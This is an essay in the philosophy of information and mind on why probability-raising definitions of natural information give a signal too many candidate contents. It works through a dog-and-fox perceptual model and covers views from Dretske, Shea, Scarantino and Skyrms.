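# The trivialization problem for probability-raising accounts of information

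## What it means for one state to carry information about another

Natural information is what one state of the world indicates about another through a regular connection, as smoke indicates fire. A tree's rings carry natural information about its age, and a ringing doorbell carries information about whether someone is at the door. Many philosophers now analyse this relation in terms of probability. In the simplest version, one state carries information about another when it makes the other more probable, which they call probability raising.

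Any state makes a great many others more probable. If raising a state's probability is enough to carry information about it, then any state carries information about a great many others, and saying that it carries information about a particular one tells us very little. This is the trivialization problem. It is most serious for philosophers who want natural information to help explain how a brain state comes to be about something, such as a dog across the field. They need to explain why the state is about the dog and not about one of the countless other things whose probability it raises.

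### Dretske's definition

The probabilistic accounts grew out of a much stricter one, which the American philosopher Fred Dretske set out in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. It is still a common starting point: *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) departs from it on several points but begins there. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

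Pr(s is F | r and k) = 1, while Pr(s is F | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that a state obtains if and only if Pr(state | signal, k) = 1 and Pr(state | k) < 1, where Pr(X | Y) is the probability of X given Y, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal, together with k, has to make the state certain, and k alone must not. For example, a fuel gauge reading carries the information that some fuel is left if and only if the driver's background knowledge leaves open that the tank is empty, and adding the reading raises the probability that there is fuel to 1.

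What a signal tells a receiver depends on k, the receiver's prior knowledge. The philosopher of biology Ulrich Stegmann retells Dretske's example in his survey *Evolution and information*. A nut lies under one of four shells. Players who have already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty learn from an empty shell 3 that the nut is under shell 4. A newcomer who missed the earlier rounds learns from the same empty shell only that the nut is not under shell 3.

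Dretske also required the probabilities to rest on a law of nature. Suppose that whenever a woman calls her friend, a stranger across town coincidentally calls his. The ringing of her friend's phone carries no information about what the stranger is doing, because neither call depends on the other.

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. First, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that s is F and G, since the probability of the conjunction can be as low as 0.82. Second, Dretske held that a faithful copy of a faithful copy should still carry the information the original carried (his "xerox principle"), but in a chain of two links of 0.91, the probability from one end to the other can be only about 0.83. Third, any threshold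 below 1 looks arbitrary and separates information from knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red, so there seems to be no reason to say that you have the information that it is.

Even on accounts that require certainty, a signal carries more than one piece of information. A signal that carries the information that a thing is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Dretske accepted this for information, but for the content of beliefs he added a rule that selects the most specific piece.

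### The charge of strictness

Almost nothing in nature meets the standard of certainty, as the philosopher of science Patrick Suppes pointed out in *Probability and information*, a commentary printed with Dretske's précis in 1983. A reviewer had offered the example of a Geiger counter, whose click carries the information that the source has emitted an alpha ray if it makes the emission certain. Suppes answered that no working counter's click does this. Experimenters expect some false alarms and some misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. We also ordinarily speak of information without certainty. When a lawyer is on holiday and his office knows only his travel plans, we say the office has information about where he is.

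Suppes also rejected Dretske's reasons. He replied that two fairly certain claims are less certain together than separately, which is a familiar fact about evidence. Copies of copies degrade, as anyone who has used a copier expects, and he thought a theory of information should allow for this. These replies seem right, but as the bag of balls example shows, information understood this way no longer amounts to knowledge.

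Andrea Scarantino named the difficulty the "Stringency Problem" in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015). Dretske could defend his account in some cases by treating certain background facts, such as sound wiring in the doorbell and the absence of a button-pressing demon, as fixed conditions of the channel that do not count against certainty. Scarantino replied that children who ring and run away, unlike the demon, are a normal part of the world in which doorbells work, and that they keep the probability of a visitor below 1 when the bell rings. Dretske later required only that the correlation have some explanation, rather than a law behind it, but he still required it to be perfect. Ruth Millikan had also judged lawful information too rare to explain what actual animals do.

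Animals have good reason to act before they are certain. As Nicholas Shea observed in a review of Millikan's work, being caught by a predator is so harmful that it is worth acting on signs that merely raise the probability that one is nearby.

### Three graded definitions

Shea's own account appeared in *Consumers need information* (2007). R carries the correlational information that a condition X obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason and within some region of space and time,

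chance(X | R occurs) > chance(X | R does not occur).

Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, put forward a close relative. If a signal's being F carries natural information about an object's being G, then

Pr(o is G | s is F) > Pr(o is G | s is not F).

They wrote this as a necessary condition only, but they plainly meant it to be sufficient too. Scarantino then generalised it. On his 2015 definition a signal carries "incremental" natural information about a state, relative to background data d, if and only if

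Pr(state | signal and d) ≠ Pr(state | d).

The two earlier definitions compare a state's probability given the signal with its probability in the signal's absence. The last compares it with the prior, the state's probability before anyone takes the signal into account. The prior is a weighted average of the state's probabilities with and without the signal, so a signal that raises the probability above one baseline also raises it above the other. The choice of baseline affects only the size of the change.

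One real disagreement concerns what carries the information. A type is a repeatable kind, such as alarm calls in general, and a token is a single instance, such as one call on one morning. For Shea, a token carries information because its type does. Scarantino and Piccinini begin with tokens, that is, with a particular thing's having a property at a time. The choice matters for events that don't repeat. In Millikan's example, a girl's mitten on the path to the side door carries information that she is home from school, although there is no long series of mittens and homecomings from which to calculate a frequency. Scarantino answers that a probability can be the degree of belief that the evidence makes reasonable, rather than a frequency, and a single mitten can raise that degree of belief.

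Shea and Scarantino also disagree about accidental correlations. Shea excludes them because he thinks they explain nothing. Scarantino includes them, using Nelson Goodman's example in which all the coins in Goodman's pocket happen to be silver. For someone whose background data include that fact, the news that a coin is in the pocket carries information that it is silver, even though a copper penny would not turn silver if put there. Scarantino thinks the accidental connection makes the information unreliable, but that it is still information. He grants in a footnote that a theory of representation may have to restore the requirement that correlations be non-accidental, which is a sizeable concession for anyone interested in information mainly because of representation.

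Shea counts only increases in probability as carrying information, whereas Scarantino counts any change. Scarantino imagines a patient who has a 0.1 probability of having each of dengue, measles and flu. When a fever appears, the probabilities become 0.0001 for dengue, 0.99 for measles and 0.1001 for flu. On his definition, the fever carries information about all three diseases, though the information about dengue is negative and there is almost none about flu.

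Shea's definition also needs a way to choose the region, and Millikan complained that without one it picks out nothing definite. She gives the example of a marine bacterium that steers by the earth's magnetic field. In northern waters, magnetic north is also the direction of water with less oxygen, which these bacteria need. This isn't true in the southern hemisphere, so the strength of the correlation depends on how much ocean one counts. Scarantino settles the matter by making a signal's informativeness relative to a receiver and the data available to it. He compares this to a tree's being climbable for a squirrel, a fact that is objective even though it holds only relative to the squirrel.

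### A high probability and a raised one

The later arguments all depend on a distinction that the word "correlation" obscures, between a state's probability given the signal, called its posterior, and whether the signal raised that probability. A state can have a high posterior because it was already probable without the signal, and a signal can raise a state's probability while leaving it low.

Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, supposes that 20% of As occur with a B. If Bs never occur without As, an A raises the probability of a B from 0 to 0.2. If Bs are just as frequent without an A, 20% of As still occur with a B, but an A does not raise the probability of a B. The same holds at 70%, because a state that is common anyway will accompany almost any signal.

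Stegmann recounts Robert Rescorla's experiments on rats, in which a tone sometimes preceded an electric shock. When shocks followed 40% of tones and never came otherwise, the rats learned to associate the two as strongly as they could, and they learned nearly as well when the figure was 20%. But when the probability of a shock was 20% with or without the tone, they hardly learned the association, although shocks followed the tone as often as in the second case. This is some evidence that learners can use probability raising but not mere coincidence.

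In the opposite case, a signal raises a probability but leaves it low. In Scarantino's example, a state has a probability of 0.02 with the signal and 0.01 without it. The signal doubles the probability, but the state almost certainly does not obtain. Scarantino therefore objects to Shea's wording, on which the signal carries the information *that* the state obtains, and prefers to say that it carries information *about* the state. Rudolf Carnap made the same distinction for scientific evidence in 1950, between how firm a hypothesis is and how much firmer the evidence makes it. Scarantino's full description of what a signal conveys includes both quantities.

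### A small model

This report uses one hypothetical example throughout. An animal has a visual state R that depends only on a pattern C on its retina. R occurs with probability 0.9 when C is present and 0.01 when C is absent. Three situations in the world can produce C.

- A dog is in view (D). Its prior is 0.10, and it produces C with probability 0.9.
- A distant fox is in view (F). Its prior is 0.05, and it produces C with probability 0.4.
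- Neither is there. This has a prior of 0.85 and produces C with probability 0.02, through shadows, bushes and the like.

Exactly one of the three is the case at any time, so they form a partition. R depends only on the pattern C, so once it is settled whether C is present, it makes no further difference to R whether a dog or a fox is out there. Philosophers say that C screens off the dog and the fox from R.

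To find out how much R raises the probability of a dog, start with how often the pattern occurs:

Pr(C) = 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.090 + 0.020 + 0.017 = 0.127.

R occurs in most of those cases and, by misfiring, in a few of the others:

Pr(R) = 0.127 × 0.9 + 0.873 × 0.01 = 0.1143 + 0.0087 = 0.123.

When a dog is present, R can likewise come about with the pattern or without it:

Pr(R | D) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.811.

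Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, by dividing the probability of a dog together with R by the probability of R:

Pr(D | R) = (0.10 × 0.811) / 0.123 = 0.0811 / 0.123 = 0.659.

So R raises the probability of the dog from 0.10 to about 0.66. The difference measure subtracts the prior from the posterior, which gives 0.559. The ratio measure divides the posterior by the prior, which gives 6.59. Scarantino uses the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which gives a result in bits (here about 2.7) that is positive when the probability rises, negative when it falls and zero when it stays the same. The same calculations apply to the other two situations.

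| Situation | Prior | Posterior given R | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (D) | 0.10 | 0.659 | +0.559 | 6.59 |
| Fox (F) | 0.05 | 0.149 | +0.099 | 2.97 |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.192 | −0.658 | 0.23 |

The ratio and difference measures can rank states differently. A rise from 0.001 to 0.05 has a ratio of 50 but a difference of only 0.049, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 has a ratio of only 1.8 but a difference of 0.4. The table also shows that one state can raise the probability of another without making it high. R nearly triples the probability of a fox and cuts that of "neither" by more than three quarters, but "neither" is still more probable than a fox given R.

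By Dretske's standard, R carries no information that a dog is there, because 0.659 is less than 1. R does carry information about the dog under each of the graded definitions, though Shea's also requires that the link from dogs to R hold for a common natural reason, as it would with an ordinary working eye.

### Information and content

Sometimes R occurs when no dog is in view. Has anything gone wrong? The answer depends on whether the question concerns information or representation.

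The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of "mean". Spots mean measles, he held, only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even when a distracted driver rings them on an empty one. Dretske thought information was like the spots, and wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Representations are like the rings, because a representation has a content, something that must be the case for it to be correct, and so it can be incorrect. Dretske therefore had to explain how a state that occurs only when its object is present could ever misrepresent, a puzzle that Millikan pressed early on and that *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* sets out.

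When a correlation is imperfect, a signal can occur without the condition it usually accompanies, but this alone does not amount to error. Scarantino and Piccinini hold that when children ring the doorbell and run away, the ring still carries the information that a visitor is *probably* at the door. Given the ring, this is true even though no one is there. Shea accepts that such signals also carry correlational information, but Stegmann points out that on Shea's wording the information is that the condition obtains. In this case the information would be false, and falsehood was supposed to be the mark of representation. The probabilistic reading avoids this problem, so it is better for keeping information and representation distinct.

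On that reading, R carries the same natural information every time it occurs, namely that a dog is about 66% probable and a fox about 15%. That information is not mistaken when a fox caused R. But if R *represents* a dog, it is in error whenever a fox causes it, and an animal that runs away as a result is mistaken about what is there. To count these cases as errors, we first need a reason to assign R the content "dog", because R also raises the probability of a fox, of the pattern on the retina and of many other things.

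## Why probability raising yields too many contents

The obvious way to give R a content is to say that it represents whatever it makes more probable. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, write this rule down for beliefs formed in perception. A type of belief b has the content X if and only if

Pr(X | B) > Pr(X),

where B is the proposition that the organism has a belief of type b at the time. They know of nobody who defends the rule, and Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, call a version of it naive. It is still the right place to start, because it is what a theory of content comes to when it uses natural information and nothing else.

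Artiga and Sebastián apply the rule to photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Activity in these cells makes it more probable that certain photons are striking the retina, but also that the sun is shining, that the subject is awake and that the shops are open. By the rule, the activity represents all of these, yet it is hard to believe that a cell in the retina represents that the shops are open.

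The trouble comes from four premises:

1. If one state raises the probability of another, it carries information about it.
2. Every state raises the probabilities of countless others.
3. The information a state carries fixes its content. A state represents whatever it carries information about, with no further condition.
4. Content is determinate enough to allow error, so that a representation can be right on one occasion and wrong on another.

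The first two premises imply that R carries information about countless states, and adding the third implies that R represents all of them. Then no single condition determines whether R is correct, and we can't say whether the animal has made a mistake when a fox triggers R. This conflicts with the fourth premise, so we must reject at least one of the premises.

Premise 1 follows from the graded definitions of information. Millikan's early account was stricter and counted a correlation only if it was strong enough to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through natural selection or learning. As Stegmann notes, this makes information a relation between a sign, what it signifies and a user, so the account already involves use before it introduces representation.

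Premise 3 is an extra claim that does not follow from defining natural information as probability raising. It appeals to philosophers who hope to explain representation in terms of natural information.

Artiga and Sebastián support premise 4 with a case of mimicry. The drone fly is harmless but has evolved to look like a honeybee, so predators that avoid bees avoid it too. If the predator's brain state means "bee", its behaviour makes sense because it has mistaken a safe meal for a dangerous one. If the state means "drone fly", we can't explain why the predator passes up harmless food. So explaining what animals do seems to require contents that can be false.

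Some philosophers give up premise 4 and take the whole pattern of probabilities as the content. Many more give up premise 3 and add a condition that selects one state from the candidates. How much that condition must rule out depends on how many candidates there are, which is what premise 2 concerns. There are several independent ways to establish premise 2.

### Near and remote causes

A dog makes the retinal pattern C more probable, and C makes R more probable, but it does not follow that a dog makes R more probable. Roche gives a counterexample in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, using a card drawn from a standard deck. If the card is a heart, the probability that it is red rises from 1/2 to 1. If it is red, the probability that it is a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1/2. But if it is a heart, the probability that it is a diamond falls to 0.

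The inference is safe when the middle link screens off the first from the last, as C screens off the dog from R. Roche sets out the proof, which is due to Tomoji Shogenji. Because C screens off D, we can calculate the probability of R given a dog from the probability of C alone:

Pr(R | D) = Pr(R | C) × Pr(C | D) + Pr(R | not-C) × Pr(not-C | D).

Without any information about the dog, the probability of R is

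Pr(R) = Pr(R | C) × Pr(C) + Pr(R | not-C) × Pr(not-C).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Pr(R | D) − Pr(R) = (Pr(C | D) − Pr(C)) × (Pr(R | C) − Pr(R | not-C)).

The last bracket compares R's probability with and without the pattern. To compare it with R's prior instead, note that Pr(R | C) − Pr(R) is 1 − Pr(C) times that bracket. So

Pr(R | D) − Pr(R) = (Pr(C | D) − Pr(C)) × (Pr(R | C) − Pr(R)) / (1 − Pr(C)).

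If the dog raises the probability of the pattern and the pattern raises the probability of R, every factor on the right-hand side is positive, so the dog raises the probability of R. In the running model, the right-hand side is 0.773 × 0.777 / 0.873, or 0.688. Direct calculation gives the same increase, with a dog raising the probability of R from 0.123 to 0.811.

So far this shows that causes raise the probability of R, whereas premise 2 needs R to raise the probability of its causes. Bayes' theorem closes the gap, because it implies that

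Pr(D | R) / Pr(D) = Pr(R | D) / Pr(R).

Whenever one side is greater than 1, so is the other. Probability raising is therefore symmetric, so R raises the probability of every link in the chain that leads to it.

The chain extends back beyond the dog. Suppose the dog lives in a yard whose gate is open a fifth of the time. The dog is in view 30% of the time when the gate is open and 5% of the time when it is shut, which keeps its overall probability of being in view at 0.10. If the gate affects R only through the dog, the same formula applies, with the gate replacing the dog and the dog replacing the pattern. An open gate raises the probability of R from 0.123 to 0.276, and R raises the probability of an open gate from 0.20 to 0.449. The same reasoning applies to whatever led someone to leave the gate open, and to earlier causes, as long as each cause makes its effect more probable. There are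 also many links between the dog and R, such as the light leaving the dog's coat and the state of each layer of cells on the way to the brain.

The effect gets weaker with distance. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, show why. In the formula, the increase that C gives to R is multiplied by

(Pr(C | D) − Pr(C)) / (1 − Pr(C)),

which can't exceed 1, and equals 1 only if a dog makes the pattern certain. For the step from pattern to dog the multiplier is 0.885, and for the step from dog to gate it is 0.222. This gives near causes an advantage over remote ones, and it makes trouble for any rule that picks whichever state R raises most. For premise 2, however, it only matters that the multiplier never falls to zero while each link makes the next more probable. The open gate gets a smaller increase than the dog does, but by the graded definitions R carries information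 about both.

The argument doesn't need strict screening off. Roche shows that probability raising still passes along the chain if adding the first link to the middle one never lowers the probability of the last, whether or not the middle one holds. Suppes had found the same condition in 1986. Under this looser condition, a remote cause can matter more than a near one. Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with the descendants of Queen Victoria, who carried the gene for haemophilia. Her son Leopold had the disease, and so did Rupert, the son of Leopold's daughter Alice. If we know only that Alice was a carrier, the probability that Rupert has the disease is one half. If we know only that Leopold had it, the probability is higher, because Alice may then have been a haemophiliac herself, in which case Rupert was certain to be one. Describing Alice only as a carrier or not omits whether she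 had the disease, which affects the probability that Rupert has it. In vision, by contrast, the dog plausibly affects the brain state only through the retina, so the simple formula should hold if we describe the state of the retina fully enough.

### Side effects

R also raises the probability of things that neither cause it nor result from it. Hans Reichenbach worked out the mathematics for two effects of one cause, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that it is the same as for a chain. Suppose an animal can smell dog on the breeze half the time when a dog is in view and 2% of the time otherwise, and that, once it is settled whether a dog is there, the smell and R have no further bearing on each other. Then

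Pr(smell | R) − Pr(smell) = (Pr(D | R) − Pr(D)) × (Pr(smell | D) − Pr(smell | not-D)),

which is 0.559 × 0.48, or 0.268. R takes the probability of the smell from 0.068 to 0.336, although it is a visual state and the smell has no part in producing it. The open shops in Artiga and Sebastián's example presumably get in the same way. The time of day affects both the light on the retina and the hours people keep, so photoreceptor activity is evidence about both.

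If probability raising is enough for content, R's contents also include its effects. If R makes the animal run, R raises the probability that the animal will soon be somewhere else.

Roche and Sober consider only causal theories, on which a belief's content must be something that can cause the belief. This sensible restriction rules out the smell, the opening hours and everything in the future, but it leaves the gate, the dog, the fox, the retinal pattern and everything between them. The argument from the four premises needs only two candidates, as long as one can be true while the other is false.

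### Adding "and" and "or"

A different method yields new states without any new causes. Take any state Z that is independent of the dog and of R, alone and together, such as a coin's landing heads in another town. Then

Pr(D and Z | R) = Pr(D | R) × Pr(Z), and Pr(D and Z) = Pr(D) × Pr(Z).

When we divide the posterior by the prior, Pr(Z) cancels, so "a dog is there and the coin landed heads" has the same ratio as "a dog is there", 6.59. The difference between the posterior and the prior is multiplied by Pr(Z), so it falls from 0.559 to 0.280 but remains positive.

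The probability of "D or Z" is Pr(Z) + (1 − Pr(Z)) × Pr(D). Given R, the formula is the same with Pr(D | R) in place of Pr(D). So R raises the probability of "D or Z" by 1 − Pr(Z) times the amount it raises the probability of D. With a fair coin, the increase is again 0.280. It would be zero only if Z were already certain.

Ten coin tosses illustrate the scale of the problem. They have 1,024 possible outcomes, and any set of these outcomes ("all heads", "at least one tail", "more heads than tails") defines a state that has nothing to do with the dog. There are more than 10^300 non-empty sets, and for each one, R raises the probability that a dog is there and the tosses had one of the outcomes in that set.

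More natural examples exist too, because the ratio can stay the same without full independence. It stays the same whenever, given that a dog is there, R makes no further difference to the probability of Z. If all dogs set off R equally well, then R raises the probability that a brown dog is there, or a spaniel, or a dog born on a Tuesday, all in the same ratio.

Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, since evidence for a hypothesis also seems to support that hypothesis combined with an unrelated claim. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction*, look for a solution in measures that give more support to the hypothesis on its own. They compare the ratio and the difference with the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the running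 model, adding "and the coin landed heads" leaves the ratio at 6.59, halves the difference, and lowers the likelihood ratio from about 17.4 to 9.3. R therefore supports the compound less on two of the three measures, but still supports it on all three.

Shea's requirement of a common natural reason does not exclude the compounds. He meant it to exclude coincidences, and this is not a coincidence, because R will raise the probability of "a dog is there and the coin landed heads" wherever dogs produce R and coins are fair. The coin plays no part in explaining the increase, but excluding the compounds for that reason means requiring more than a non-accidental rise in probability, which amounts to rejecting premise 1.

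The table collects the results for the running model.

| State | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.659 | +0.559 | 6.59 |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.149 | +0.099 | 2.97 |
| Dog or fox | 0.15 | 0.808 | +0.658 | 5.39 |
| Pattern C on the retina | 0.127 | 0.929 | +0.802 | 7.32 |
| Dog, and a coin lands heads | 0.05 | 0.330 | +0.280 | 6.59 |
| Dog, or a coin lands heads | 0.55 | 0.830 | +0.280 | 1.51 |
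| Gate open | 0.20 | 0.449 | +0.249 | 2.24 |
| Smell of dog | 0.068 | 0.336 | +0.268 | 4.95 |

The values in the first row don't identify the dog as what R is about. "Dog or fox" has a higher posterior and a larger difference, and the pattern on the retina scores higher than the dog in every column.

### When raising fails to spread

R can raise the probability of a state without raising the probability of everything that state entails. For example, R raises the probability that there is a fox, which entails that there is either a fox or no animal. But R lowers the probability of "fox or no animal" from 0.90 to 0.341, because the probability of no animal falls far more than the probability of a fox rises. By contrast, if a state is at least 90% probable given R, so is everything it entails.

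A signal can even raise the probabilities of two states while lowering the probability that at least one of them obtains. In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon takes an example from Carnap in which ten people, each equally likely to win, enter a chess tournament. Three are local juniors (a man and two women), two are local seniors (both men), two are juniors from out of town (both men), and three are seniors from out of town (all women). The news that a woman has won raises the probability that the winner is from out of town from 5/10 to 3/5, and does the same for the probability that the winner is a senior. But the probability that the winner is from out of town or a senior falls from 7/10 to 3/5, because local juniors make up three of the ten players but two of the five women. Salmon also imagines a doctor whose evidence supports viral pneumonia and supports bacterial pneumonia, but counts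 against the patient's having pneumonia at all.

Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, generated 10 million probability distributions at random to estimate how often evidence that raises the probabilities of two hypotheses lowers the probability of their disjunction. This happened in about 10% of the distributions in which the evidence raised both. His proof also shows that it can't happen when the hypotheses exclude each other. The change in the probability of "X or Y" is the change for X plus the change for Y, minus the change for "X and Y", which is zero when X and Y exclude each other. A dog and a fox exclude each other in the running model, so "dog or fox" had to appear in the table, and the disjunction problem can't be avoided in a case like this one.

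Roche and Sober find that the rule that a state represents whatever it makes more probable passes their test for the disjunction problem. The test requires only that there be some probability distribution on which a theory yields the content X and neither Y nor "X or Y". They supply one in which the belief raises the probability of X from about 0.18 to 0.39 and lowers that of Y from 0.65 to 0.22, which lowers that of "X or Y" from 0.82 to 0.61. The belief in this example is strong evidence against Y, whereas the rule fails when a belief is evidence for the thing that people mistake for its object. Roche and Sober call passing such weak tests a minor victory.

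The limit on premise 2 does not shorten the list of states. The probabilities of a state and its negation add up to 1, so if R lowers one, it raises the other. For example, R lowers the probability of "fox or neither", so it raises the probability of the negation, "dog". Whenever R changes the probability of a state, either that state or its negation goes on the list. For R to be informative about only a few things, it would have to be exactly independent of nearly everything else.

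### Which cases count

Probabilities of this kind also depend on the reference class, which is the set of occasions we use to calculate them. Stegmann imagines a forest in which footprints of a certain shape are very good evidence of quail. If the forest also had many pheasants that left the same prints, the footprints would raise the probability of quail by much less, even though the prints and the quail would be the same.

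In the running model, the choice can change which states R makes more probable, as well as by how much. R raises the probability of a fox just when Pr(R | F) is greater than Pr(R). A fox gives R a probability of 0.366, and in the field the prior of R is only 0.123, so R raises the probability of a fox there. Near a boarding kennel, a dog is in view half the time, a fox is in view 5% of the time, as in the field, and neither is in view the remaining 45% of the time. The animal's eye works as before, but the prior of R is now 0.436. Because this is greater than 0.366, R lowers the probability of a fox from 0.05 to 0.042. If the animal spends half its time in each place and we pool the occasions, R raises the probability of a fox from 0.05 to 0.065.

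On Shea's definition, in the field R carries the information that a fox is present. At the kennel it does not, and over the animal's life as a whole it does. This correctly describes three different statistics, but it is a problem if R is supposed to have a content, because we would not expect the content to change when we draw the boundary in a different place.

Shea (2008), in *R.G. Millikan, Varieties of Meaning*, discusses two ways to fix the reference class. One is to include the instances that the animal using the sign is inclined to act on, but this requires some difficult judgements about what it would do in circumstances that never arise. Millikan preferred to look for the reason behind the correlation and to extend the correlation's domain as far as that reason does. For example, a mother's face changes slowly, which explains why the face that goes with her today will go with her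 next year. This is an improvement where one reason accounts for one correlation, but it is less clear that it settles the case of the fox. A distant fox produces a pattern like a dog's because of its shape and the optics of the eye, and that reason holds both in the field and at the kennel. The number of dogs differs between the two places, and the animal's range might include any number of fields and kennels.

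### The damage to a theory of content

"Too many contents" could mean several things, and it is useful to separate them because a repair for one may do nothing for another.

One problem is indeterminacy, the failure to single out one content. Suppose a fox produces the pattern C, which produces R in an animal that sees it, and the coin lands tails. If R means "dog", the animal has made a mistake. If R means "fox", "dog or fox" or "pattern C", it has not. If R means "dog or heads", it has made a mistake, but would not have if the coin had landed heads. The content of R also affects how often the animal errs in general. When R occurs, the animal is wrong about 7% of the time if R means "pattern C", 19% if it means "dog or fox", 34% if it means "dog" and 85% if it means "fox". Unless something selects one of these contents, there is no fact about how reliable the animal's vision is, although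 we assume there is one whenever we say that it sees well or badly.

Combining all the candidates into a single content would avoid choosing among them, but the result is uninformative. If R represents that all the states on its list obtain, it represents that a dog and a fox are both there, which the model excludes. R would then be wrong every time it occurred, as would any state that raises the probabilities of two incompatible things. Suppose instead that R represents that at least one of the states obtains, and take just "dog", "fox", "pattern C" and "dog or heads". These are all false only when R misfires with no animal in view, no pattern on the retina and a coin that lands tails, which happens on about 3% of the occasions when R occurs. Now add "dog or tails", which R also makes more probable. The coin must land heads or tails, so the combined content can't be false. Both methods give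 a determinate content, but we learn nothing from either about what the animal takes to be in front of it.

The third problem is ubiquity, since too many states count as representations. Even if we had a good rule for deciding what each representation represents, we would still need to know which states are representations. Artiga and Sebastián call an answer to the first question a semantic theory and an answer to the second a metasemantic one. They argue that information doesn't help with the second, because any state in a causal chain carries information about its possible causes and effects, and we don't want to hold that all such states represent something. The symmetry of probability raising illustrates this. R raises the probability of a dog, so a dog raises the probability of R, and by the same rule the presence of the dog represents the state of the animal's visual system. The dog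 even scores higher on the difference measure, raising the probability of R by 0.688, while R raises the probability of the dog by 0.559. A theory that requires contents to be causes of the states that represent them can block this result, since R doesn't cause the dog. But the dog does cause paw prints and a shadow, which don't seem to be representations in the sense in which a visual state is one.

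None of this counts against probability raising as an account of natural information. A tree's rings can carry information about both its age and the droughts it has lived through. Stegmann separates what scientists mean by "information" from how organisms use probabilistic relations. The abundance of these relations is not a problem for the second question, because organisms respond to very few of them. If a rat has already learned that a noise predicts a shock, and a light then accompanies the noise, the rat does not learn to expect a shock from the light alone, although the light raises the probability of a shock. Quail that fell ill after drinking blue water learned to avoid blue water, but those that fell ill after drinking flavoured water did not learn to avoid the flavour.

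## Treating the whole pattern of probabilities as the content

Having many contents is a defect only in a theory that is meant to pick out one. In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal's content is all the changes it makes to the probabilities. On this view we don't have to decide whether R is about the dog or the fox. R makes a dog much more probable, a fox somewhat more probable and an empty scene much less probable, and its content is that whole pattern.

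### Skyrms's vector

To write such a content down, list the states that the source could be in and calculate for each one the log ratio that Scarantino uses, the base-2 logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. The content of a signal is then a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers:

⟨log₂ [Pr(state 1 | signal) / Pr(state 1)], log₂ [Pr(state 2 | signal) / Pr(state 2)], …⟩

If the signal rules a state out altogether, Skyrms writes −∞.

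Scarantino works through an example of Dretske's in which a source can be in one of four states, each with a prior of 0.25. After the signal, their probabilities are 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. Dretske thought the best we could do was to say that the source is *probably* in state 2. Skyrms's vector is ⟨−1.84, 1.68, −1.84, −2.06⟩, where each entry is the base-2 logarithm of a state's new probability divided by its prior. For state 2, this is log₂(0.8 / 0.25), or 1.68.

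Listing all four posteriors would generalise Dretske's answer, but it would also give content to a signal that changed nothing. A coin toss in another town, for example, leaves the probabilities of dog, fox and neither at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, and those are posteriors too. Skyrms's vector for the toss is all zeros, which seems right.

Scarantino objects that the vector lists amounts without the states they belong to, so a signal about the weather and a signal about a disease could have the same content. He concedes in a footnote that Skyrms could easily add the names of the states. He also objects that the vector leaves out the posterior probabilities, although receivers use signals to find out what the world is probably like. Peter Godfrey-Smith had already made the second objection in a review of Skyrms's book.

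The missing posteriors are the more serious problem, as the running model shows. R's vector over dog, fox and neither is ⟨2.72, 1.57, −2.15⟩. Suppose the same animal is somewhere else, where a dog is in view 2% of the time and a fox 23.5%. R happens to be exactly as frequent there as in the field, and each ratio equals Pr(R | state) / Pr(R), so the vector is the same. But given R, the probability of a fox there is 0.70 and that of a dog only 0.13. An animal that ought to run from dogs and ignore foxes should respond to R differently in the two places.

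Scarantino therefore defines a signal's informational content as a statement of the log ratio and posterior probability of every state of the source. In his example, the content is that state 1 is countersupported by 1.84 bits and has a probability of 0.07, that state 2 is supported by 1.68 bits and has a probability of 0.8, and so on. A signal has content about a source only if it changes the probability of at least one state. He allows the numbers to be rough. The content of an eagle alarm call might be that an eagle is far more probable than before and very probable overall, and that other predators are improbable.

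### Does the vector leave anything out?

Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, holds that the vector without the posteriors captures everything a signal signifies. He traces the log ratio to Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where the aim was to measure how strongly a string of symbols favoured one interpretation over others. The vector for smoke has large positive entries for fire, danger and low visibility, and a strongly negative one for a thunderstorm. Signals with similar meanings have similar vectors. For example, dark clouds and low air pressure have similar vectors because both go with rain.

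This removes some of the trouble caused by R's many candidate contents. R can make a dog and a fox each more probable, even though they can't both be there. The combined content isn't empty either, because other signals change the probabilities differently.

Isaac also cites some experimental support from Bullinaria and Levy, who compared ways of extracting word meanings from how often words occur near each other, and tested the results on tasks such as picking synonyms. Vectors of log ratios did best, but only after every negative entry was replaced with zero. With the negative entries left in, they did worst of all the representations tested. Isaac attributes this to the limited sample of text, in which many words happen not to occur together. He may be right, but the vectors that did best record only increases in probability, whereas his theory requires the decreases as well. The vectors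 also capture how words relate to one another, not how they relate to the world.

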